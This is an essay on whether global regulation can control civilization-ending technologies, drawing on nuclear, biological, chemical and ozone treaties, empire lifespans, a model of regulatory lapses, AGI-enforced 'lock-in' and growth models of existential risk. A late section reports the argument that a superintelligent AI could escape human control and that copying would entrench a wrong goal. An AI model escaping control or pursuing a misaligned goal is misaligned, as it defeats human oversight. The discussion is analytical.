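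Inspectors' samples showed in 1992 that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted, but this finding did little to stop it from building a bomb. Other states tried threats, aid and sanctions over the next decade. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, as the treaty allows any member to do with three months' notice, and tested a bomb in 2006.

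Security treaties often contain no formal penalties. As Kaplow observes in *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations*, violators may still face sanctions or even military attack, but other states decide whom to punish. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Nobody has bombed North Korea's, probably because its artillery can reach Seoul and it now has nuclear weapons. This gives states that cheat a reason to do it quickly, so that they become too dangerous to punish.

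### Germs and gas

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans its members from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but nobody inspects their laboratories. A state that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three sponsors. Around the time it signed, it was setting up Biopreparat, a network of ostensibly civilian institutes that grew to employ tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it, and they learned the programme's size only when one of its senior scientists defected in 1989.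 Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

Negotiators spent the 1990s drafting an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would be unlikely to catch cheats but might expose the secrets of American companies and biological defence programmes. This was a milder form of the problem that arose over nuclear weapons in 1946. In one respect the problem is worse for biological weapons, because a small stock of germs can grow into a large one within days.

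The Biological Weapons Convention may still have done some good. No government now claims a right to biological weapons, and the law supports scientists who refuse to work on them. But Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, three years before his government signed the convention, so the treaty did not cause the largest known act of biological disarmament.

Inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention has worked well on governments that no longer wanted chemical weapons and poorly on Syria, which still found them useful. The convention took effect in 1997 and gave a new agency the power to inspect chemical plants and watch members destroy their stocks. The United States destroyed the last declared stocks in 2023, bringing the total destroyed by all members to more than 70,000 tonnes. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, but the agency's own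 investigators later concluded that it went on to attack its own people with sarin and chlorine.

### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every UN member state has joined, is the best example of successful global regulation. At first its members agreed only to halve their production of CFCs. They tightened the schedule several times in the 1990s and added other chemicals, and they have now phased out about 99% of the substances it controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066.

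The Montreal Protocol is easy to revise. Once members have agreed to control a chemical, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limit for everyone, and no state has to ratify the change. Richer members pay poorer ones to switch to other chemicals. Bess compares small political changes to compound interest because they can build up powerfully over time. The protocol fits that description better than the Biological Weapons Convention, whose members have not managed to add inspections in fifty years.

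Governments report their own production, but scientists can check the total by sampling the air. In 2018 they announced that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although governments had reported almost no production. Other scientists traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

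Companies had some alternatives to CFCs before the Montreal Protocol, but Dugoua (2021), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, finds that the treaty's restrictions substantially increased research and innovation on substitutes. Advocates of regulating other technologies therefore need not wait until a good substitute exists, because a credible ban gives companies a reason to look for one.

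Many companies switched to HCFCs, which damage the ozone layer less than the chemicals they replaced but also warm the climate. The treaty's members later restricted these too. *An International Climate Success Story* (Rooper, 2024), a post for a group that campaigns for climate policy, reports the first recorded fall in the atmospheric concentration of HCFCs, of three quarters of a percentage point. Regulators had at first encouraged the use of HCFCs, and it took them more than thirty years to achieve this fall.

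### Why ozone was easier than arms

A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. They could sell the replacements to the same customers. The United States also had a good reason to act alone. Its officials estimated in the 1980s that the Montreal Protocol would bring Americans benefits of about 3.6 trillion dollars, mostly by preventing skin cancer, at a cost of 21 billion. Even if no other country had joined, the estimated benefits to Americans would have been about 1.4 trillion dollars. These figures depend on the value that officials placed on lives far in the future, but the benefits exceeded the cost by so much that a large error would not have changed the decision.

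Secretly making CFCs also brought little advantage, since a country could earn only some money from cheap foam and refrigerators. But a country that secretly kept ten atomic bombs after all the others had disarmed could threaten the whole world. Countries therefore fear being cheated much more in an arms treaty, and their fear grows as the others disarm.

Scientists could detect violations of the ozone rules from air samples taken on a mountain top or an island. They didn't need to enter factories, so the monitoring gave the Soviet military nothing to fear. The ozone layer could also withstand some cheating. Producers of CFC-11 broke the rules for about six years before anyone announced the problem, and the damage was small enough to repair.

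Climate change lies between the two. In 2019 the *New York Times* argued that the world could solve it with the methods that had worked for ozone. Legal Planet's reply, *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019), agreed that both problems involve industrial gases that build up and alter the atmosphere everywhere, but denied that the ozone treaty was a role model. CFCs were a small part of the chemical industry, whereas almost every part of the economy has relied on fossil fuels. Outsiders can measure both kinds of gas, so a lack of verification does not explain why governments have done so much less about carbon dioxide.

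### What the statistical evidence shows

Famous cases may be misleading, because people remember striking successes and failures. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, looked for every study that had measured the effect of a treaty among more than two countries. The work took ten years, according to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, an organization that campaigns for global democracy. The team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records, found 224 quantitative studies and pooled results from the 82 of higher quality. The evidence covers 53 treaties, with 199 estimates of their effects.

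*International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, published in advance, described the researchers' method, including comparisons by subject and by type of enforcement. This makes it less likely that they searched the data for a striking result.

Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect on average. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, add that some treaties may have done harm. Studies associated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with worse human rights practices and more child labour. Among studies of social outcomes, two of the largest beneficial effects, including a fall in child labour, came from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade.

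The team also compared complaint, oversight, transparency and enforcement procedures as ways of holding states to account. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was associated with better results. Agreements also seemed to work better when fewer countries negotiated them, which is consistent with Underdal's law.

These results are bad news for anyone who expects treaties to save the world, but they do not show that most treaties are useless. To compare outcomes as different as tariffs and torture, the researchers converted each result into a z-statistic:

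z = estimated effect ÷ standard error.

A z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. An estimated improvement of 2% with a standard error of 1% gives a z of 2, and so does an improvement of 20% with a standard error of 10%. With four times as much data, the standard error would typically halve and z would double, even though the treaty worked no better. A pooled z-statistic therefore shows how clearly researchers have detected an effect, not how large it is. Economists can study trade between thousands of pairs of countries every year, so part of the apparent advantage of trade treaties may come from better data.

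The method is also poorly suited to the treaties that matter most for human survival. Every country joined the Montreal Protocol, so there are no non-members to compare with its members today. A treaty that halved the chance of nuclear war might have no visible effect for a century. And the 53 treaties are a tiny sample of the 250,000 or so that exist, because scholars studied the ones they found interesting and could measure.

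The finding on enforcement is the most useful for this argument, but governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already mean to keep. *Pursuing Environmental and Social Objectives Through Trade Agreements*, by Francois, Hoekman and colleagues, provides a partial check. It uses data from more than 180 countries over several decades to study clauses on labour standards, the environment and civil rights in trade agreements. It compares each country that accepts such a clause with a weighted mixture of other countries that had followed a similar path until then. It distinguishes enforceable clauses from unenforceable ones and finds no consistent improvement overall. A penalty achieves little if no government will impose it, and governments seldom want to disrupt profitable trade over another country's labour laws.

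### Selection, near misses and luck

States choose which treaties to join, which makes it hard to tell what a treaty has changed. Suppose 180 states each have a 1% chance of ever building a certain weapon, while ten ambitious states each have a 50% chance. If the 180 sign a ban and the ten refuse, outsiders will be fifty times as likely as members to build the weapon, even if the ban has no effect.

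The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably also looks somewhat more effective than it is. Many of its members lacked the money or scientists to build a bomb, or had no enemies that would have made one worthwhile. Others, such as West Germany and Japan, relied on American nuclear weapons for protection. But the treaty may have helped keep such states from seeking their own weapons by assuring each of them that its neighbours weren't seeking them either. Nobody can observe what would have happened since 1970 without the treaty, so it is uncertain how much this assurance mattered.

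Selection can also make a treaty look worse than it is. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties to gain diplomatic favour, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them. If they do, a researcher who compared members with non-members could blame the treaty for abuses that would have happened anyway.

Hoffman and colleagues found larger effects when researchers measured a treaty's impact from the date states signed it rather than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman take this as a sign that negotiating and signing change what governments consider normal. But governments could equally be signing treaties after they have decided to change their policy.

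The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is even harder to interpret, because it may have depended partly on decisions that no treaty required. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he could not be sure. He was right, and sunlight on clouds had apparently triggered the warning.

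Somebody always stopped the war in time, but there have been too few such incidents to give much confidence that the safeguards hold. If there have been ten serious alarms and no wars, a 26% chance of war at each alarm would still be compatible with the record at the usual 95% confidence level. Likewise, eighty years without a nuclear war rule out only a constant yearly risk above about 3.7%.

It is also unclear whether regulation deserves the credit. Fear of retaliation probably did more than any treaty to stop the superpowers from attacking each other. Their arsenals grew for decades under the first arms agreements. The world's stock of warheads peaked at around 70,000 in 1986 and has since fallen to about 12,000, but the steepest cuts came as the Cold War ended and both governments wanted fewer. The last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February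 2026.

### The features that went with success

The table compares the main cases on four features that might explain their results.

| Agreement | Could outsiders check? | Penalty for cheating | Who had to comply | Alternative to the banned thing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 atomic plans | Only by exposing Soviet defences | War | Mainly two rivals | None | Never began |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes, but poorly at secret sites | Sanctions or attack, if other states chose | States with advanced nuclear industries | An ally's protection, for some | Nine nuclear states |
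| Biological Weapons Convention | No | Very little | Any state with good laboratories | Other weapons | A vast Soviet violation |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes | Sanctions, if other states chose | States with chemical industries | Other weapons | All declared stocks destroyed, but Syria cheated |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes, from the air | Trade restrictions | A few large companies | Other chemicals | About 99% phased out |

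The Montreal Protocol had all four advantages, so its success does not show which mattered most. The other cases help a little. North Korea's case shows that detecting a violation is not enough if the consequences of punishing it would be too severe. The Biological Weapons Convention suggests that a promise without inspection may not restrain even a state that helped write it. Having few actors does not guarantee success either, since the negotiators of 1946 had to satisfy only two great powers and still failed.

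Having an acceptable alternative seems to have mattered at least as much as how treaties were designed and enforced. American and Russian generals could give up nerve gas because they had other weapons that worked better, and CFC manufacturers had other products to sell. There is no clear case of international regulation making a great power give up a weapon it still considered decisive.

The nuclear treaty also allows a rough estimate of how often states cheat. Its members' time in the treaty adds up to about 9,000 years. At least four of them (Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Syria) pursued secret nuclear work, which is about one violation for every 2,250 years of membership. Three of the four never got a bomb, a respectable result for a nonproliferation treaty. But if 190 states broke a ban on a world-ending pathogen at the same rate, there would be a violation about every twelve years. Not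 every violation would cause a catastrophe, but so many attempts would leave very little room for failure.

### Artificial intelligence as the current test

No treaty limits how powerful an AI system anyone may build. The strictest rules are in the European Union's AI Act, which obliges companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to document them. Companies with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act exempts military systems, and companies can avoid many of its duties by not offering their models in Europe.

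In the White House accord of September 2026, six large American technology companies promised President Trump to maintain internal controls and bring in outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. In 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, which can inform governments but cannot bind them.

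The United States and China are the two leading AI powers, and so far they have agreed mainly to talk. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other of incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) prints both governments' announcements. The next exchange is planned "by November 2026" in the American version and in November in the Chinese one, and only the American version calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

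On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to share their best methods of testing advanced AI models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that nobody should have illusions about the two countries' differences.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, within the promised period, though it is unclear whether officials also held the formal exchange. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders there that the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, a Brazilian report from the same day, said the two governments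 still had to settle the details of the incident channel.

When he returned, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Other states would find this very hard to verify, because an observer who sees a drone strike a target cannot tell whether an officer considered the decision, pressed a button out of habit or had no part in it.

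Zaidi and Dafoe compared AI with early nuclear technology in 2021 and found several reasons to expect AI to be harder to control. Private companies lead its development, much of the science is public, and its dangers are less visible than those of a nuclear bomb. Once a state has enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after a first strike, it gains little from more, but there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being an advantage. An inspector who examined a rival's most advanced model might also learn how to copy it, which would revive the conflict between openness and security that helped defeat the plans of 1946.

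AI shares one advantage that helped the ozone treaty, which is that only a few companies build the most powerful systems, though that may not last. But governments have found no substitute for the most capable models that they would accept while a rival had those models, and neither the United States nor China has offered to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

The incident channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The hotline let leaders communicate quickly in an emergency but did not limit weapons. The two countries did not begin inspecting each other's missile bases until 1988, under a treaty signed the year before.

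## Whether a regulatory system could last for thousands of years

The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their long-range nuclear weapons in 1972, and the last such treaty expired in 2026. Those 54 years of arms control may have helped prevent a war. But half of the plutonium in the warheads will still exist in 24,000 years, and the knowledge of how to use it may last as long as civilization does. As long as people can build a weapon that could end civilization, someone has to keep controlling it, or restore control quickly each time it fails.

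### How long states and empires last

No global regulator has existed long enough to show how long one would last. The oldest international organization still operating, the Central Commission for the Navigation of the Rhine, was founded only in 1815. States and empires have a much longer record.

Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, found that the lifetimes of ancient empires fit an exponential distribution. The chance that an empire lasts at least t years is then

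e^(−t/T),

where T is the average lifetime. On this pattern the risk of collapse doesn't depend on age, so an empire that has stood for five centuries is as likely to fall next year as one founded a decade ago. The sample was small, with 41 empires from between 3000 BCE and 600 CE.

In *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, Ciliberti (2025) repeated the test with 168 empires from the last five thousand years. They lasted a mean of 298 years and a median of 210, compared with a mean of about 220 in Arbesman's sample. The exponential curve again fitted well. It implies that about six empires should have lasted more than a thousand years, and five did, among them Venice and the kingdom of Elam in ancient Iran. A statistical test did not reject the curve, but the test was lenient because Ciliberti had taken the curve's average from the same data.

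In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer and colleagues (2023) found that a premodern state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after its foundation and then levelled off. They studied hundreds of states using survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study the risk of death. According to an article on the website Resilience, two separate databases gave the same result, and the risk stayed high after it stopped rising. A person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, so few people live past 100, but a state whose risk has stopped rising can, with luck, last much longer than average. In China, however, dynasties of the past two thousand years lasted at most about 300 years, according to Washington State University.

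The studies may disagree because empires enter the record late. Ciliberti found that the average empire had already reached about two thirds of its greatest size when his data on it began. If new states are relatively safe, his data may leave out some of their safest years. But none of these studies finds that the risk falls with age. On this evidence, a regulator that had worked for five centuries would be no safer than one that had worked for two. A regulator as durable as Ciliberti's empires would have a 3.5% chance of lasting a thousand years and practically no chance of lasting ten thousand.

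### A regulator without rivals

The history of empires is an imperfect guide to a global regulator, because rivals destroyed many of them. Ciliberti suggests that old empires were no less likely to collapse than young ones because they were always competing with neighbours who were adapting too. A global regulator would have no neighbours. If rivals caused nine out of ten collapses and that danger disappeared, the average lifetime would rise tenfold, to about 3,000 years. That is longer than any empire in the data lasted, but the regulator would still have only a 3.5% chance of lasting ten thousand years.

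The lack of rivals could also make a global regulator worse at its job. A state with a badly run army may lose a war and learn from it, but a global inspectorate could go on for decades after its inspectors had stopped looking carefully, without anyone knowing until somebody built a forbidden weapon. The regulator could also break up from within, through secession or civil war.

A regulatory system might collapse with little warning to outsiders. In Ciliberti's data, empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to their greatest size and stayed there until they collapsed. He measured size crudely, by counting the modern countries that each empire covered, so he could have missed other signs of decline. Still, the result is a reason to plan for a regulator's collapse while it looks strong.

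Survival depends on whether control continues, and control can outlast the state that provides it. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, nuclear weapons remained in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and all three had sent them to Russia by the end of 1996. Control can also fail while a state is powerful, as it did with the secret Soviet biological weapons programme.

### A model of lapses and recoveries

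Humanity could survive some failures of regulation if it restored control soon enough. China's history offers some evidence of how long that can take. After the Han dynasty fell in 220, more than three and a half centuries passed before the Sui reunited the country in 589, with only one short period of unity in between. After the Tang fell in 907, about seventy years passed before the Song had reunited most of it.

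A simple model shows what such lapses would mean for a regulator. Suppose that working control fails at an average rate of a per year, and that people restore it at an average rate of b per year once it has failed. A period of control then lasts 1/a years on average and a lapse lasts 1/b years. The share of time without control is

(1/b) ÷ (1/a + 1/b) = a/(a + b).

If control lasts 250 years on average, a little less than Ciliberti's empires, and lapses last 25 years, then a is 0.004, b is 0.04, and the world is without control for one eleventh of the time. Suppose also that the annual risk of existential catastrophe, r, is 0.2% during a lapse and zero otherwise. Counting from the start of a lapse, humanity survives for an average of

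(1/r)(1 + b/a) = 500 × 11 = 5,500 years.

In the formula, a risk of 0.2% a year during lapses means that humanity can expect to spend 500 years in lapses before a catastrophe, plus ten years under control for each of those years. Starting under control adds another 250 years.

Without any regulation, the expected future would be 500 years long. This regulator extends it to 5,500 years, which is eleven times as long but only about as long as people have had writing. The table shows how much a tenfold improvement in each part of the system would help.

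| Change | Average survival |
|---|---|
| None | 5,500 years |
| Control lasts 2,500 years instead of 250 | 50,500 years |
| Lapses last 2.5 years instead of 25 | 50,500 years |
| Annual risk during lapses is 0.02% instead of 0.2% | 55,000 years |
| All three | 5 million years |

Making lapses less dangerous helps slightly more than the other changes, but the difference is small enough that the choice of which to try first should depend on cost and feasibility. No institution in Ciliberti's data has lasted 2,500 years, so it may be easier to train people in advance to restore control, or to store food and vaccines so that more people survive a disaster during a lapse.

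Restoring control quickly becomes much more valuable if forbidden weapons take time to build. Suppose that no weapons remain when control fails and that building one takes ten years. Humanity would then last about 8,600 years on average under the original system. Making control last ten times as long would raise this to about 79,000 years, but making lapses a tenth as long would raise it to about 2.8 million, because people would nearly always restore control before anyone had a weapon. The American plan of 1946 used a similar idea when it spread atomic plants among countries so that none would have a large head start. Delay offers much less protection against a pathogen that someone could make in a few weeks.

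The model is optimistic in several ways. It assumes that people always restore control if they survive. If one lapse in ten were permanent, the average in the original example would fall from 5,500 years to 2,000. It also assumes that the danger during a lapse does not depend on what caused the lapse. A world war, for example, could destroy the regulator just when governments most wanted the weapons it had banned.

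Some risk would probably remain even while control worked. If that risk were one in 10,000 a year, the average would fall to about 3,600 years, and handling lapses better could not raise it above 10,000 years.

A 90% chance of lasting a million years would require a far more reliable system. If periods of control lasted 250 years and the annual risk during lapses was 0.2%, the average lapse could last no more than five days. If lapses still lasted 25 years, periods of control would have to average about 452,000 years, longer than *Homo sapiens* has existed.

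### How artificial intelligence might make control permanent

Bostrom's idea of a singleton seems to offer a way out of this cycle, but only while the agency can prevent every threat to its supremacy, including those from rivals and rebels. It could lose that ability, dissolve itself, or change which technologies it forbids. Anyone who expects it to last for millions of years has to explain why it would keep both its power and its purpose.

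The most detailed explanation of how a system could last that long relies on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that a person can. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the argument at length, and the philosopher William MacAskill restates and extends it in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025). In MacAskill's account, rulers have lost control of the future because they died, could not choose their successors' values, and could not build institutions that would reliably pursue their aims after they were gone. He thinks new technology could remove all these limits.

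He imagines a dominant country, company, alliance or world government that wants to preserve a constitution indefinitely. A constitution meant only to prevent catastrophe might contain little more than a ban on certain weapons and a right to inspect laboratories. The dominant power trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to aim to enforce it.

It then stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how the system behaves, in several places. Unlike a human founder's judgement, the weights can be copied exactly. Engineers can detect damage with a checksum, a short number calculated from the file that almost certainly changes if the file does, and replace a damaged copy with a good one. If each of ten copies has a one in a thousand chance of damage every year, the failures are independent, and engineers repair the copies annually, the chance of losing all ten within a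 million years is about one in 10^24. The main danger would be a single event that destroys every copy, such as a war or an order to delete them all.

The working system could still change as it learned, even if a perfect copy of the original were kept. MacAskill therefore proposes that the operators periodically reload the original so it can check whether later versions still have the same goals. He compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the American constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

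Enforcement would also depend less on people. Generals can stage coups, and police officers can refuse orders or take bribes. In MacAskill's scheme, all military and police machines would obey the constitution and prevent anyone from building machines that did not. They would consult the AGI when it was unclear what the constitution required.

A dominant power would have no rival strong enough to overthrow it, but the scheme doesn't require a world state. Two countries could sign a treaty and build all their enforcement machines to uphold it. Each would have to verify that the other's machines would uphold the treaty, which would take a much better understanding of what goes on inside an AGI than anyone has now. If they could, a treaty might become as durable as a world government. MacAskill also considers a world in which defence is so much easier than attack that no power can conquer another,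 and several coexist indefinitely.

New inventions have often upset established powers. This source of change would end if a civilization discovered every important technology, a state MacAskill calls technological maturity. He also expects advanced AI to predict natural disasters and help rulers avoid mistakes.

The rulers would not need all these abilities at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure its power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and uses those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each period is twice as long as the one before, seventeen periods cover more than a million years. With a 5% chance of failure in each period, the government would have a 42% chance of surviving all seventeen. With a 5% chance of failure in each decade instead, it would have almost no chance of lasting a million years.

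The idea therefore requires the annual risk of failure to roughly halve each time the period doubles. The studies of states and empires found nothing like that. MacAskill answers that no earlier ruler had AGI. He calls it "reasonably likely" that events within our lifetimes will have such persistent effects, but says he is not confident.

### Doubts about permanence

History has been full of upheaval, which may be a reason to expect more. MacAskill replies that a roulette wheel is also unpredictable while it spins, yet the ball always comes to rest. But the ball stops because of friction. Technological maturity might have a similar effect on history, but nobody knows whether a civilization can reach it, or whether politics would then settle down.

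In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as one of the weakest points in his argument that this could be the most important century in history. He called his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no detailed technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* later supplied much of the missing detail, but could not give an example of a locked-in system in operation.

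The most serious problem is that the AI might not do what its makers intended. Barnett and Scher write that AI developers have "no robust means to steer and control" the behavior of the systems they are building. They expect a superintelligent AI built in the near future to escape human control by default. If its goal were wrong, copying would make the mistake permanent, because error correction preserves a badly chosen goal as faithfully as a good one. The original AGI could not be relied on to find the fault, since it would have the same goal.

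The plan also requires people to build one of the most dangerous technologies before they have the regulator meant to protect them from it. Barnett and Scher would rather build the means to halt AI development first. They think developers might then need decades of research before they could safely continue. The halt would have to last those decades without help from a trustworthy AGI, but it would not have to last millions of years.

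Even an AGI that kept its original goal could misapply it to things its makers had never imagined. A ban on engineered viruses, for example, might not cover a self-copying machine invented three thousand years later. MacAskill's ghosts of Madison and Hamilton illustrate the difficulty, because the real men disagreed in 1791 about whether the Constitution allowed a national bank. A single stored AGI would give one answer, but it might be wrong. If its operators let it revise its understanding, its goals could drift, but without revision it could become useless.

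Something similar may be true of states. According to a University of Exeter announcement of the survival analysis, some past societies survived crises and lasted much longer, but "had to reinvent themselves in the process". Scheffer warned in the same announcement that modern societies are not immune to the forces that destroyed earlier ones, such as perceived unfairness and scarcity. To last for thousands of years, a regulator might therefore have to change almost everything except what it prohibits.

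Success could also weaken a regulatory system. After several centuries without an attack, many people might regard the inspectors as an expensive nuisance. Officials might relax the rules for friends or use their access for other purposes. In principle, machines would prevent this kind of decay if nobody could change their instructions, but then nobody could correct a mistake in those instructions either.

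Rare disasters are another threat. Ciliberti suspects that large empires usually fall because of an unusual outside shock, such as a massive invasion or a climate crisis. The evidence is weak, because he infers this from how well a simple growth model fits the data, not from a study of each collapse. But a disaster that strikes on average once every 10,000 years would happen about a hundred times in a million years. The solar storm of 1859 disrupted telegraph lines across Europe and North America. A regulator that depended on computers would have to survive much worse storms, or leave behind people who knew how to rebuild it.

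Thorstad is sceptical on more general grounds. In *High risk, low reward*, he allows that institutions founded to reduce existential risk might last for several centuries, but doubts that they would "stand or spawn descendants millions of years hence". In the model of lapses, a million years would contain about 3,600 lapses if the average cycle were 275 years. Humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving them all only if the average risk per lapse were no more than about one in 35,000.

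Thorstad also notes that, on his simplest model, eliminating existential risk for all time would have infinite value, but he knows of no proposed measure that could do it. His paper doesn't discuss one candidate, an AGI-enforced constitution. The history of states strongly supports his doubt about ordinary institutions, but it is weaker evidence about an institution whose officials never die and can be copied exactly. But the AGI would have to pursue the right goal, keep its enforcers loyal, prevent any rival from escaping its control, have prohibitions that cover new dangers, and survive disasters. Even if each of these had an independent 80% chance, the chance of all five would be only about 33%.

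A regulator would not have to be permanent if the danger were temporary. In the original example, with 250-year periods of control and 25-year lapses, humanity's chance of survival if it starts under control is about 92% over 500 years, 84% over a thousand years, and 18% over ten thousand. A regulator no more durable than an ordinary empire could therefore be good enough if something else made it unnecessary within a few centuries.

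## Whether wealth, defensive technology or space could replace it

Wealth, defensive technology and space settlements are the usual alternatives proposed to a global regulator. If any of them could keep existential risk very low without strong global regulation, a long future would not depend on such regulation. But an alternative that works only because governments restrict dangerous technology in the meantime still depends on regulation.

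### Becoming rich enough to be safe

Some economists think pollution rises as a poor country industrializes and falls once it becomes rich, a pattern called the environmental Kuznets curve. Richer people gain less from buying more things and have more to lose if they ruin their surroundings, so they are more willing to pay for clean air. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, applied the same reasoning to existential risk in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019).

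In his model, some people produce ordinary goods and others produce safety, which covers everything from pollution control and secure laboratories to nuclear non-proliferation treaties. In the simplified form that *High risk, low reward* gives, the two sectors produce

C = A^α × L_C and H = B^α × L_H,

where C is the output of consumer goods and H is the output of safety. A and B are the levels of technology in the two sectors, L_C and L_H are the numbers of workers, and α measures how much technology adds to output. The yearly risk of existential catastrophe is

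δ = d × C^ε ÷ H^β,

where d is a constant, ε measures how strongly consumption raises the risk, and β measures how strongly safety lowers it.

Aschenbrenner thinks ε is probably larger than β. Over the past century the world has grown much richer and more dangerous, although people seem to have spent a growing share of their income on safety. He says he found no good data on that spending. In his simulation ε is 0.4 and β is 0.3. If both sectors doubled their output, the risk would rise by about 7%. To keep the risk steady while consumption doubled, people would have to produce two and a half times as much safety.

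A society that always spent the same share of its income on safety would therefore become more dangerous as it grew. It can avoid this only by spending a larger share, and Aschenbrenner expects this to happen because extra consumption matters less to people as they get richer. In the model, the benefit of one more unit of consumption is proportional to c^(−γ), where c is consumption per person. If γ is 1.5, someone whose consumption doubles loses 29% less well-being than before by giving up 1% of it. Staying alive is worth at least as much to them as it was, so they are willing to give up a larger share of their income for safety. This is true even if they don't care about the distant future.

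Humanity has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if the risks of all future years add up to a finite total. In Aschenbrenner's model that requires γ to be greater than 1, which most empirical estimates support, and it requires safety research to keep up with a growing population. Suppose that everyone works on safety and that consumption per person stays the same. If the population grows at a rate n, total consumption grows at n and pushes the risk up at a rate εn. Safety output grows at n because there are more workers, and at a further Kn because there are more discoveries, where K is the growth in output per person that research yields for each 1% of population growth. The risk then grows at

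εn − β(1 + K)n,

so it falls only if K is greater than (ε − β)/β.

In the simulation, K would have to be more than a third. Aschenbrenner cites a range for K of 0.5 to 2 and thinks recent evidence favours the low end. But if β were 0.25 instead of 0.3, K would have to be more than 0.6. At the low end of the range, an existential catastrophe would then eventually be certain, however much people spent on safety. Aschenbrenner calls this hopeless case "surprisingly possible". Nobody has measured ε or β, so we cannot tell from the model which case applies to us.

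The model also assumes that the population never stops growing. At 1% a year, it would grow more than 20,000-fold in a thousand years. Thorstad points out that the best demographic models instead project that the population will shrink. If the population stopped growing, safety technology in the model would eventually stop improving too, and the risk would stop falling.

### The later version of the model

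Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, replaced the safety sector with a single policy choice, x, between 0 and 1. It stands for the share of technology's potential that people use for consumption, so

C = A × x and δ = d × A^a × x^b.

Technology now raises the risk. People can lower it by choosing a smaller x, for example by banning a dangerous production process or paying for a system that detects new diseases. The exponents a and b measure how strongly technology and policy affect the risk.

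Substituting C/A for x gives δ = d × A^(a−b) × C^b. If b is greater than a, people can reduce the risk every year by holding their consumption steady and putting all further gains from technology into safety. If b is smaller than a, they can survive only by cutting their consumption towards nothing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that b is greater, because otherwise nothing could save civilization. That is a good reason to study this case, but it is not evidence that b is greater than a.

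A planner who weighs consumption against survival does nothing about safety at first, while people are poor and the risk is small. The risk rises with technology until the planner begins to sacrifice consumption for safety, then falls. As before, humanity has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if γ is greater than 1. In the main simulation, technology grows by 2% a year. The risk is about 0.1% a year today and peaks at nearly 0.2% about 25 years from now, and humanity's chance of never suffering a man-made existential catastrophe is about 65%.

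More than nine tenths of the remaining risk comes after the peak, because the decline is slow. The risk eventually falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. It would have to keep falling for about 2,400 years to reach one in ten million a year, the level that would give humanity a 90% chance of lasting a million years. By then, technology would be more than 10^20 times as productive as at the peak. Thorstad notes that no economist expects exponential growth to continue indefinitely. If growth stopped a thousand years after the peak, the risk would stay at about one in 40,000 a year, still too high to give humanity that chance.

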